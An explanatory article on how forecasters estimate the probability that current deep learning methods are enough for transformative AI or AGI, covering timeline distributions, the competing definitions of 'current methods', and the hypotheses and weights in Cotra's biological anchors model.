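# The probability that current deep learning methods are enough for transformative AI

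## Timeline forecasts and the question of whether existing methods are enough

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some very advanced level of ability. Grant-makers, companies and governments use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Most of the forecasts extrapolate from the progress of today's leading AI systems, which all use a family of techniques called deep learning. They therefore assume, for at least part of the calculation, that deep learning is enough to reach that level. Some forecasters state this assumption and give it a probability. They have to estimate that probability themselves, and it has a large effect on the dates they publish.

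### Deep learning and scaling

A deep learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes training as a long series of corrections. The network processes an example, and if its output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats with the next batch of examples. Nobody programs the intermediate steps. In an image model, the early layers come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces or objects, because that reduces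 the error.

Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network give more weight to the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. Developers first train a model on an enormous and varied body of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One of the main tools for then refining the model is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The judgement may come from people or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. This later stage produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so use more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. In 2025, systems of this type solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal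 level.

Timeline forecasts rely most heavily on scaling. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, and have found that performance improves in a fairly regular way as compute, data and model size grow together. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in the field, wrote in 2022 that compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, while better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 44 since 2012. Forecasters can extrapolate from these trends if ability follows compute, and compute follows budgets and chip prices. But the trends don't show how much measured improvement it would take for a model to do, say, a research scientist's job, or whether any amount would be enough.

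In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Based largely on METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

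### The targets: TAI and AGI

Transformative AI (TAI), one of the two targets that dominate the literature, is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified this in an interview with Daniel Filan as growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Cotra deliberately left open whether the software would be one program or thousands of specialised ones, and wanted to avoid arguments over whether a machine could have feelings. Cotra granted that this makes the definition less concrete.

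Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forecasters define it more or less strictly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, uses a stricter definition. The system must be commercially available and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

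These choices change the forecast dates considerably. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Even with the same definition, the wording of the question can shift an answer by ten to fifteen years. It is therefore useful to check that two timelines forecast the same event before comparing them.

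### A forecast is a curve

Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. They usually show it as a cumulative curve, which plots the probability that the event will have happened by each year. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's 2020 forecast, the probability of TAI is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

The same curve also gives percentiles, which are the dates by which the probability of arrival reaches a given level. Cotra's 10th percentile was 2031, the median (50% probability) was 2052, and the 90th percentile was after 2100. The model's curve ended in 2100 with about 22% of the probability remaining. This remainder is the forecast's never-arrives mass, the probability that transformative AI never arrives or arrives only after the last date considered.

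Surveys collect percentiles directly. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, with a "never" option for each. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The second gap is about twice the first, which is typical of timeline distributions, as they cluster around earlier dates and have a long tail of later ones.

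The skew confuses people because it puts the single most likely year before the median. Months after publishing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

Conditional medians are another trap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. It is tempting to quote 2050 as the experts' date. But the figure leaves out the 20% of cases in which AGI does not come this century. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the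 later 2050s. (The sum is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

Six months later, Lifland and colleagues gave a very different forecast, with a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Part of the gap may be because the panel answered before METR's estimate came out. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. He found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had been even further off.

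The same information can also be expressed as a hazard rate, the chance of arrival in the next year given no arrival so far. With a constant hazard of 3% a year, the median is about 23 years away and the 90th percentile about 76, so even this simple model has a long tail. Forecasters are usually unsure what the hazard is, and this uncertainty makes their overall hazard estimate fall as years pass without arrival. A forecaster who gives even odds to a constant hazard of 10% and a constant hazard of 1% starts with a combined hazard of 5.5%. After twenty years without arrival, it falls to about 2.2%, because such a long wait is much more likely under the 1% hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses the same effect in AI agents that fail partway through long tasks, and traces it to demography in the 1970s.

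How progress happens also affects the tail of the forecast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) mathematically models a runaway in which AI improves AI. If progress consists of many small ideas, the model's arrival times cluster tightly, around 16.65 months with the illustrative settings. If it consists of a few large ideas, the distribution is wide and right-skewed. Early arrivals also become more likely, with 14 to 20% falling within the first year, because a big idea can come early as well as late. The settings are illustrative and not a forecast, but the results suggest why a forecaster who thinks a major insight is still missing should widen their range of dates as well as shift it later.

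### The sufficiency probability

The current paradigm means large neural networks trained by gradient descent, with the methods in use at the time of the forecast. The sufficiency probability, p, is the probability a forecaster gives that this paradigm is enough for TAI or AGI. The remainder, 1 − p, is the probability of the new-insight branch, where something else has to be found first.

Suppose forecasters A and B agree about everything that happens if current methods are enough, including how fast compute will grow, how much transformative AI will need, and when someone will pay for it. For simplicity, suppose they also agree that if current methods are not enough, transformative AI will not arrive before the end of 2045. They disagree only about the probability that current methods are enough, which A puts at 90% and B at 50%.

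| Arrival by the end of | If current methods are enough (A and B agree) | A's forecast, p = 90% | B's forecast, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 2035 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 2040 | 75% | 68% | 38% |
| 2045 | 90% | 81% | 45% |

A's median is about 2036. B's is later than 2045, at a date that depends on how long B thinks the missing insight will take. A and B agree about compute trends, though someone who saw only their medians might think they disagree about chips or budgets. The gap between their probabilities grows from eight percentage points in 2030 to thirty-six in 2045.

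Forecasters have sometimes put the probability that current methods are enough near 0% or 100%. Cotra told Filan that there was an "artificial bi-modality" in how people talked about timelines before the 2020 report. One cluster thought that computers as powerful as the brain were already cheap and AGI could come any day. Another thought deep learning could not get there, so AGI was perhaps 70 years away. Cotra thought that, with so little known, individual forecasters should spread their probability out more, and the report assigned 10% probability to the possibility that all its estimates of the required compute were far too low. A forecaster who extrapolates compute to a date without allowing for the methods failing is in effect assuming a 100% probability that they are enough.

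### Why forecasters have to judge it

Forecasts of when TAI will arrive can't be checked against a track record the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days can later count how often it rained, but the arrival of TAI is a single event with no close precedent. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and note that experts dispute whether current approaches can reach AGI, as well as when. Clearer definitions do not resolve the dispute, and people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

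TAI's absence so far does not settle the question either, since current methods might be enough but need more compute, or might never be enough. It is some evidence against the methods being enough, and its strength depends on how likely the forecaster thought TAI was by now if they were. For example, a forecaster might have started with p at 70% and thought that, if the methods were enough, there was a 20% chance of TAI by now. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, TAI's absence lowers p to 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3), or about 65%. If the forecaster had instead put that chance at 80%, p would fall to about 32%.

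Rapid progress is ambiguous in a similar way. It should raise p to the extent that a forecaster who doubted the methods would have expected them to stall by now, and doubters disagree about when they should stall. Bengio and colleagues, writing early in 2026, considered it plausible that progress before 2030 would plateau, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Scorecards like Todd's help more with estimating pace than with estimating p, since they cover predictions a year or two out, and a forecaster can get all of these right and still be wrong about how far current methods will eventually go.

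Developers would show that the methods assumed in a forecast are enough if they used them to reach TAI. But reaching it with new methods wouldn't show that the old ones were insufficient, because they might have got there a few years later.

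## What "current methods suffice" can mean

Two forecasters who both give current methods a 70% chance of being enough can be making different claims, because "current methods" can mean anything from one existing network design to any procedure that a big enough computer could run. Each looser reading allows everything that the stricter ones allow, so a consistent forecaster's probability cannot fall as the reading loosens.

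| Reading of "current methods" | What developers may do | What would count as a new insight |
|---|---|---|
| One architecture | Make an existing design, such as the transformer, larger and train it on more data | Any other architecture |
| Ordinary refinement | Also tune the design, the data and the training, as they do every year | An advance as big as the transformer |
| Any neural network | Also invent new kinds of network and new ways to train them | A system that does its main work without a neural network |
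| Any affordable search | Also let computers search for a design, for example by simulating evolution | An idea that no affordable search would find |

Of these readings, ordinary refinement is the one that matches the current paradigm.

Even the one-architecture reading is imprecise. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, lists the changes that leave a model "transformer-like". A model still qualifies even if its developers replace attention with an approximation that needs less compute, add an external memory or recurrent connections, mix in other types of layer and attach a search tool.

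A claim that specifies only the architecture also leaves open how the model is trained. The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether a transformer-like model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* copies the bet, and one trader there stopped betting against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If so, transformers could still lead the benchmarks while the methods around them change a great deal. Traders in that market put the chance that a transformer-like model still leads at 64%, and forecasters gave a similar statement 98% on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). A transformer could lead every benchmark in 2027 and still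 never become AGI, so neither figure is the probability that current methods suffice.

Whether an advance counts as a refinement or a new insight depends on how big a new insight has to be. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the earlier networks they replaced for language. Someone who takes "current methods" to include only refinements would call that architecture a new insight, while someone who includes any neural network would still call it a current method. Altman could be right even if plain transformers would have reached AGI eventually.

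*For the Record* (2023), an anonymous post predicting that deep learning will not be enough for superintelligence, offers a rule of thumb for what counts as deep learning. A method qualifies if it has at least millions of randomly initialised parameters, arranges them in largely uniform layers, and updates them with a simple algorithm such as backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight affects the error. One reply used the term much more broadly, claiming that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning. Under that definition the probability is 100%, which gives no information about timelines.

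Hybrid systems are harder to classify. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about what language models lack compared with the brain, expected AGI to be a language model with some extra parts that do the work of the brain regions beneath the cortex. No one can know whether those parts would be a refinement or a new insight until someone builds them. Another reader of *For the Record* declined to give a firm probability because the answer depended heavily on how much non-neural machinery the definition allowed and whether everything had to be in one network.

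Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, suggests asking how new a paradigm AGI would need. It arranges the field as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to chatbots and then reasoning models (2024). Critics who say that language models cannot become AGI disagree about where on this tree AGI would branch off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning, but not from a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Both would reject the claim that scaling transformers is enough for AGI, but LeCun could accept that neural networks in general are enough.

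### Does simulating evolution count as scaling?

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single network with one set of weights that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. An online discussion of Gato that year turned into an argument about the loosest reading of "current methods suffice". A safety researcher at DeepMind, who was not surprised by Gato, wrote that developers literally could scale up 2020 algorithms and get TAI, given some engineering and enough good data. This surprised another participant, who had assumed the researcher was about as unsure as Cotra. They turned out to disagree about which of Cotra's hypotheses counted as scaling.

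*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) sets out six hypotheses about the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 methods, each based on a quantity from biology. The lowest estimate is based on the computation a brain does in one human lifetime and has a median of about 10^28 FLOP. Three others assume an ordinary neural network scaled up to about ten times the brain's estimated computing power. Their medians are about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The highest, at about 10^41 FLOP, is based on all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

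The second participant took "scaling existing algorithms" to cover roughly the first twelve orders of magnitude of compute above 2020 levels. The participant argued that the hypotheses beyond that range describe a search for new algorithms, and that they take so much compute that it is odd to say anyone "could" do it. The participant estimated that about half of Cotra's probability fell within the range. Cotra had reserved only 10% for the possibility that every estimate was far too low. Her forecast therefore implies about a 50% probability that current methods suffice on this participant's reading, and as much as 90% if all the hypotheses count.

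The DeepMind researcher counted all three neural network hypotheses as scaling up 2020 algorithms, including the one at 10^38. Whether imitating evolution counted depended on the procedure. Simulating a world of agents controlled by neural networks, and training those networks by gradient descent, would count. Writing a string of code that works like DNA, changing it at random and keeping whatever does better would not, even if the budget were the same.

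A sixth hypothesis, based on the human genome, raises the same problem inside Cotra's own framework. Its median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, well below the highest neural network estimate, because it assumes that TAI needs only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, some 750 million. Each parameter would take part in millions of operations per step, compared with between 1 and 100 in an ordinary network. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network quickly, since they would need to know far more about how a small genome codes for a large brain. This version of the hypothesis therefore needs an invention, even though it requires less compute. Cotra found it more plausible to treat the genome as a guide to how much slow, long-term training an ordinary network would need.

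The DeepMind researcher claimed that some amount of compute, however absurd, would be enough, provided that the extra engineering was closer to tuning than to inventing the transformer. This claim is close to trivial if compute is unlimited. The researcher agreed that simulating the physics of an entire planet for billions of years would eventually produce intelligence, though nobody knows the starting conditions, but did not think that training simulated animals with 10^41 FLOP would clearly work.

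A loose reading is still useful for limiting how long TAI might take. Karnofsky defended Cotra's method on those grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If a very expensive search would produce TAI, then TAI need not arrive later than the point when developers can afford that search, and they may well find something cheaper first. This gives a forecaster little help in deciding whether the methods companies use today will produce TAI.

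### How big is an insight?

A forecaster who prefers the stricter readings has to say what would count as a new insight. In November 2020, readers of an online forum gave probabilities for whether AGI would come from deep learning with small variations or need further insights "on a similar level to deep learning". One reader asked what such an insight would look like and tried to sort some examples.

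This reader counted reinforcement learning and the original mathematical model of a neuron among past advances on that level. Future ones might be a successor to backpropagation, an alternative to the standard artificial neuron, or a full simulation of a brain. The reader ranked several long-standing problems lower, such as getting a model to choose its own training examples well and making it robust to inputs designed to fool it. The reader considered automated searches for better network designs borderline.

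The reader asked whether people who expected more insights meant major or minor ones. Someone else was surprised that so many expected insights as large as deep learning, and charitably suggested that they must not consider deep learning very important. The discussion didn't settle what people meant. Two people could agree that all AGI needs is a better way for models to choose their training examples, and still answer the forum's question differently because they disagree about how large an insight that would be.

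Solving a problem can also show that it didn't require a new insight. A participant in the Gato discussion had been unsure whether good learning across text, images and actions would take another substantial advance, and Gato's results suggested that it would not. Someone who had listed this as a missing insight in 2020 would have had to remove it, even though nobody had found a new insight.

### The reference date moves

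Cotra estimated the compute needed to train TAI with methods from a fixed date, which Epoch AI summarizes as the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The date is slightly flexible, because Cotra allowed researchers roughly two to five years to try to design the system. Forecasters who speak of "today's methods" use a date that moves forward every year. Once developers adopt an advance, it counts as a current method, so the claim that current methods are enough becomes easier to satisfy.

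Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster saw a 50% chance that the methods of the time were enough, a 20% chance that they needed one particular insight, and a 30% chance that they needed something more. By 2026, developers have found that insight and use it everywhere. The forecaster can now give "today's methods" 70% without becoming more optimistic about the methods of 2020. Anyone comparing the two published figures might attribute the 20-point rise to evidence.

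The same effect can make a sceptic look inconsistent. One forum commenter pointed out that someone who thought in 2010 that AGI was two key insights away, and now thinks it is one away, may have been right both times if the transformer was the first insight.

People can disagree about whether the paradigm has changed. Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* treats reasoning models as a new paradigm, following models that only predicted the next word. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, says that inference scaling, meaning spending more computation while a model answers, is not a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* agrees with Raschka. It quotes Cotra's distinction between steady improvements and breakthroughs that make it feasible to train TAI when that had been practically impossible, and judges the 2024 change to reasoning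 models too small to overturn the old paradigm. If that is right, reasoning models support a 2020 claim that ordinary refinement of existing methods would be enough, but if they are a new paradigm, they are evidence that the methods of 2020 lacked something.

Small improvements matter too, because they compound. Astral Codex Ten cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress makes compute about three times as effective each year. Over six years, that is a factor of about 730. If the estimate held for a result that would take 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods, that result would take a little over 10^28 with 2026 methods. A company with 10^29 FLOP available could then get the result with 2026 methods but not with 2020 methods, even without a breakthrough in between.

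### "Enough" is different from "first"

Forecasters are often asked what the first AGI will be built with, which is easier to check than whether current methods are enough. Barnett's Metaculus question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* had a median forecast of 95%. The probability that current methods are enough could be higher than that, since they might be enough even if another approach produces AGI first. It could also be lower, since AGI might require a new kind of neural network that would still count as deep learning.

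Suppose a forecaster gives current methods a 70% chance of being enough. In 10% of those cases, a method without neural networks produces AGI first, which leaves 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. In the other 30% of cases, current methods are missing something, but 60% of the time the new insight still builds on neural networks, which adds 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The probability that the first AGI is based on deep learning is therefore 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81, or 81%, which is 11 percentage points higher than the probability that current methods are enough.

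The gap can be much wider. A forecaster might think current methods have only a 50% chance of being sufficient, but that no rival method would reach transformative AI first and that 90% of possible missing insights would build on neural networks. Their answer to Barnett's question would then be 0.50 + (0.50 × 0.90) = 95%.

*For the Record* makes a separate prediction for each of the two ideas. The weaker prediction is that deep learning will not be enough for superintelligence. The stronger one is that the first superintelligence will not contain any deep learning, so even a few neural network layers for processing images would prove it wrong. The reader who could not put a firm number on the weaker prediction readily gave the stronger one a probability of less than 15%.

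### What an estimate has to specify

A usable estimate has to specify which methods count, as of what date, and what they must achieve, including whether one system must do everything. The forum's 2020 questions defined AGI as a unified system, while Cotra's definition of TAI doesn't require one. The DeepMind researcher in the Gato discussion expected separate networks that use one another as tools to be more economically useful than a single generalist. If that is right, the same methods could produce TAI well before they produce a unified AGI.

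The compute limit and the deadline matter most for the hypotheses in which TAI takes the most compute. According to figures that Astral Codex Ten cites, the compute available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it would reach 10^31 around 2034, 10^38 around 2047 and 10^41 around 2052. With a deadline of 2040, the methods of 2020 could be enough if TAI takes 10^31 FLOP but not if it takes 10^38. The deadline therefore implies a compute limit, and the real limit may be tighter because spending cannot grow at this pace forever.

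An estimate that specifies all of this might read, "There is a 60% chance that neural networks trained with methods published by the end of 2026, using at most 10^30 FLOP, would be able to do nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2040, even if nobody found anything better." The last clause makes this an estimate of whether the methods are enough, regardless of which methods developers first use to reach that capability.

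## The hypothesis weights in the biological anchors model

Cotra's 2020 forecast is a mixture model, meaning that it averages several distributions. Each distribution has a hypothesis weight, the probability that its hypothesis is right. Her six compute hypotheses share 90% of the weight, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

The estimates assume that researchers using the methods of 2020 would have whatever data and training environments they needed. They are for a single model that would be transformative if companies ran copies of it throughout the economy. A separate calculation estimates when a developer could afford the compute.

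### How the compute estimate works

For four of the hypotheses, Cotra uses the same formula:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience in each training example, and K × P^α is the number of examples.

F is measured in FLOP per "subjective" second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person would in one second, which for a language model is three or four words, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's median estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, and she set F ten times higher, at 10^16. She told Filan that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than natural ones, but that a transformative model could do without some human abilities, which perhaps lowers the requirement by one order of magnitude.

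P is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network. Cotra estimated it from F by assuming the model would use each parameter about as often as existing networks do. This gave about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training examples, and K and α determine how many. With her central value of 0.8 for α, doubling the number of parameters increases the number of examples needed by about 74%.

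H, the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, while a model that learns StarCraft only from wins and losses gets none until it finishes a ten-minute game. The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota model learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy, so it had less to learn from whole games.

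Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), a model with 3 billion parameters that uses 10^11 FLOP per second, and a K of 1,700. Training would take about 65 billion hour-long examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at the prices she assumed. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a skill with so little commercial value.

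### Why the horizon is so uncertain

The three neural network hypotheses differ only in H, the horizon length. The short-horizon range runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium range from there to about 12 days, and the long range from there to 32 years. In the middle of the medium range, the model would need roughly 10^14 examples of 32,000 seconds (nearly nine hours) each. At 10^16 FLOP per second, training would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. A horizon a thousand times longer would require a thousand times as much compute.

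Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for a long horizon starts from how slowly gradient descent learns. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft model, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players need a few years. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, since it would have to take over jobs or research that its training did not cover. She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning procedure by hand. They would more likely have to train a model to develop its own, which is known as meta-learning. Natural selection produced animals that learn efficiently, but it acted on how they fared over whole lifetimes. By analogy, each training example might have to last months or years.

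Researchers can shorten the horizon in several ways. They can reward an action now because they expect it to pay off later, as parents do when they reward homework. They can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. What a model learns on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules for adding two-digit numbers also work for twenty-digit numbers. And some valuable work, such as deciding whether to invest in a company, takes only hours or days.

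Training would probably mix examples with short and long horizons, and the effective horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the examples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody had measured anything like this share for a transformative task, so the choice between short, medium and long horizons was largely a matter of judgement.

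### The six hypotheses and their weights

Each weight is Cotra's probability that a hypothesis describes the least compute that would be enough for transformative AI. The running total at each hypothesis is the probability that it, or one that requires less compute, is right.

| Hypothesis | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
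| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | Above the evolution estimate | 10% | 100% |

(Some summaries, including Epoch AI's, swap the weights for the short and long horizons. These are the figures in Cotra's report.)

The lifetime hypothesis starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in a billion seconds (about 32 years) at 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. She still gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%. It would be right only if a model much smaller than the brain were enough, or if researchers found a way to train large models on far less data than past trends suggested. She saw no good reason to expect either within a few years.

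Cotra gave the short-horizon hypothesis a weight of 20% because human feedback, chained reasoning steps and skills that transfer to longer tasks might together make long training examples unnecessary. Several researchers had also told her that learning to predict what happens next could account for most of the training compute.

Cotra gave the genome hypothesis 10%, mainly as a guess at how many long examples an ordinary network would need. The video game calculation counts against it. If a model needed only about 750 million examples, roughly one per byte of a mouse's genome, training it to pick up new games would have cost two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways and had not produced such a model.

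Cotra gave the medium horizon the largest weight, 30%. She started from a horizon of months or years, and found it easier to believe that shortcuts would reduce this by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six.

Cotra derived the weights for the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses from cumulative probabilities. She judged there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work. The hypotheses requiring less compute already totaled 65%, so the long-horizon hypothesis got 15%. She put the chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work at 90%, which left 10% for evolution and 10% for the possibility that none of the hypotheses would work.

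The evolution estimate is very rough. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performs 10^4 FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. She thought researchers could improve on evolution in fairly obvious ways but didn't lower the estimate, partly to make up for computation she had left out, such as that needed to evolve whatever came before neurons.

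Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise, and that nearly all the criticism was about them. Some critics thought the lifetime hypothesis was right, while others thought training would need nearly as much computation as evolution. When she tried giving every hypothesis the same weight, the median date and the probability of TAI within 30 years hardly changed, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years were quite different. This makes sense because equal weights would roughly triple the weight of the lifetime hypothesis, the only one whose median compute requirement a developer might soon have been able to afford. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis also barely changes the model's estimates, since the more extreme hypotheses roughly cancel out.

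Astral Codex Ten also argues that we can now rule out the short-horizon hypothesis, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. But the effective horizon measures how long a model waits for feedback in training, not how long a task it can do afterwards. Under the short-horizon hypothesis, a model trained mostly on quick feedback would still learn to do long tasks. Systems that can work for hours are evidence for the hypothesis if developers trained them mostly on quick feedback, and little evidence either way if they didn't.

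### Removing compute levels that were already affordable

Some of the distributions gave substantial probability to amounts of compute that companies could already buy in 2020. AlphaStar's training run used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a run of that size or slightly larger could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least have built something with massive economic impact.

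She therefore truncated the distributions, setting the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and making no adjustment above 10^27. Between those levels, the reduction shrank steadily with each order of magnitude. She then rescaled each distribution to add up to 100% again.

The lifetime hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability and the short horizon about 10%, while the others each lost less than 5%. With its cheapest outcomes gone, the median of the lifetime hypothesis rose from about 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Cotra also treated the loss as evidence against the hypothesis as a whole and took it into account when she chose the weight. Working backwards from the final 5%, a loss of this size implies a starting weight of only about 7%, so most of her scepticism must have come from her other arguments. (Cotra describes the update as almost a factor of two, which is more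 than a 30% loss would produce.)

People who thought TAI might be five years away objected to this step, telling Cotra that she was overestimating how efficient markets are and nearly ruling out their view in advance. She told Filan that she partly agreed, but found it hard to believe that TAI could cost $1 million and nobody had paid for it. If TAI cost $30 billion, she had no strong view on whether someone would already have paid for it. She guessed that if she had put little trust in markets and expected sudden progress, her timelines would have been at least five years shorter, and possibly ten.

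The argument is strongest near 10^23 FLOP, where developers had trained models and could see what those models did. Nobody had tried a run of 10^26 FLOP. The lack of a transformative model at that scale shows mainly that no company was confident enough in the result to pay for the attempt, and companies could have been wrong to doubt it.

### The case for 80%

Cotra called the long-horizon hypothesis a "naive default view" that errs on the conservative side. It assumes that transformative AI would require a model about ten times the size of the brain, with an architecture like those of 2020 and data needs that grow with model size roughly as they do for existing models. It also assumes that the model would have to be trained on examples that last months or years, with no shortcuts.

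She saw two main ways for this to fail. Gradient descent might get stuck on mediocre solutions and never find a transformative model, even if the network were large enough to be one. Or the method might work but need much more compute than she had estimated, for instance because the brain is more powerful than she thought. She had no strong reason to be confident in either. Simple versions of gradient descent had already produced many useful abilities, including language modeling, which seemed important for transformative work. Models were still poor at learning new skills quickly, but they might simply have been too small. She thought the framework implied that the best models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong.

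These arguments are better at answering objections than at showing that the hypothesis is right. Models of 2020 would have learned slowly whether they were too small for meta-learning or gradient descent had some deeper limit, so a forecaster can't tell from their slowness which explanation is right. Their slowness does count against the genome hypothesis, which implied that meta-learning should already have been possible with little compute. The comparison with bees is also hard to use as a test, since people can disagree about whether a program that writes essays is more capable than an insect that navigates and forages.

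The success of language models is more direct evidence, because gradient descent kept finding useful abilities as the networks grew, where many people might have expected it to stall. But the long-horizon estimate is about fifteen orders of magnitude more compute than the largest training runs of the time used, so this evidence covers only a small part of the range of compute up to that estimate.

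Cotra could see how someone might put the probability at about one third instead of 80%, but not much lower. If that person kept the same relative weights for the five hypotheses that require less compute, the probability of TAI by 2052 would fall from 50% to a little over 20%, plus whatever the evolution hypothesis contributed by then.

### The case for 90%

Cotra thought there was a 10% chance that even the evolution estimate would be too low. She considered 25% defensible. She did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more, but granted that she might be missing some arguments.

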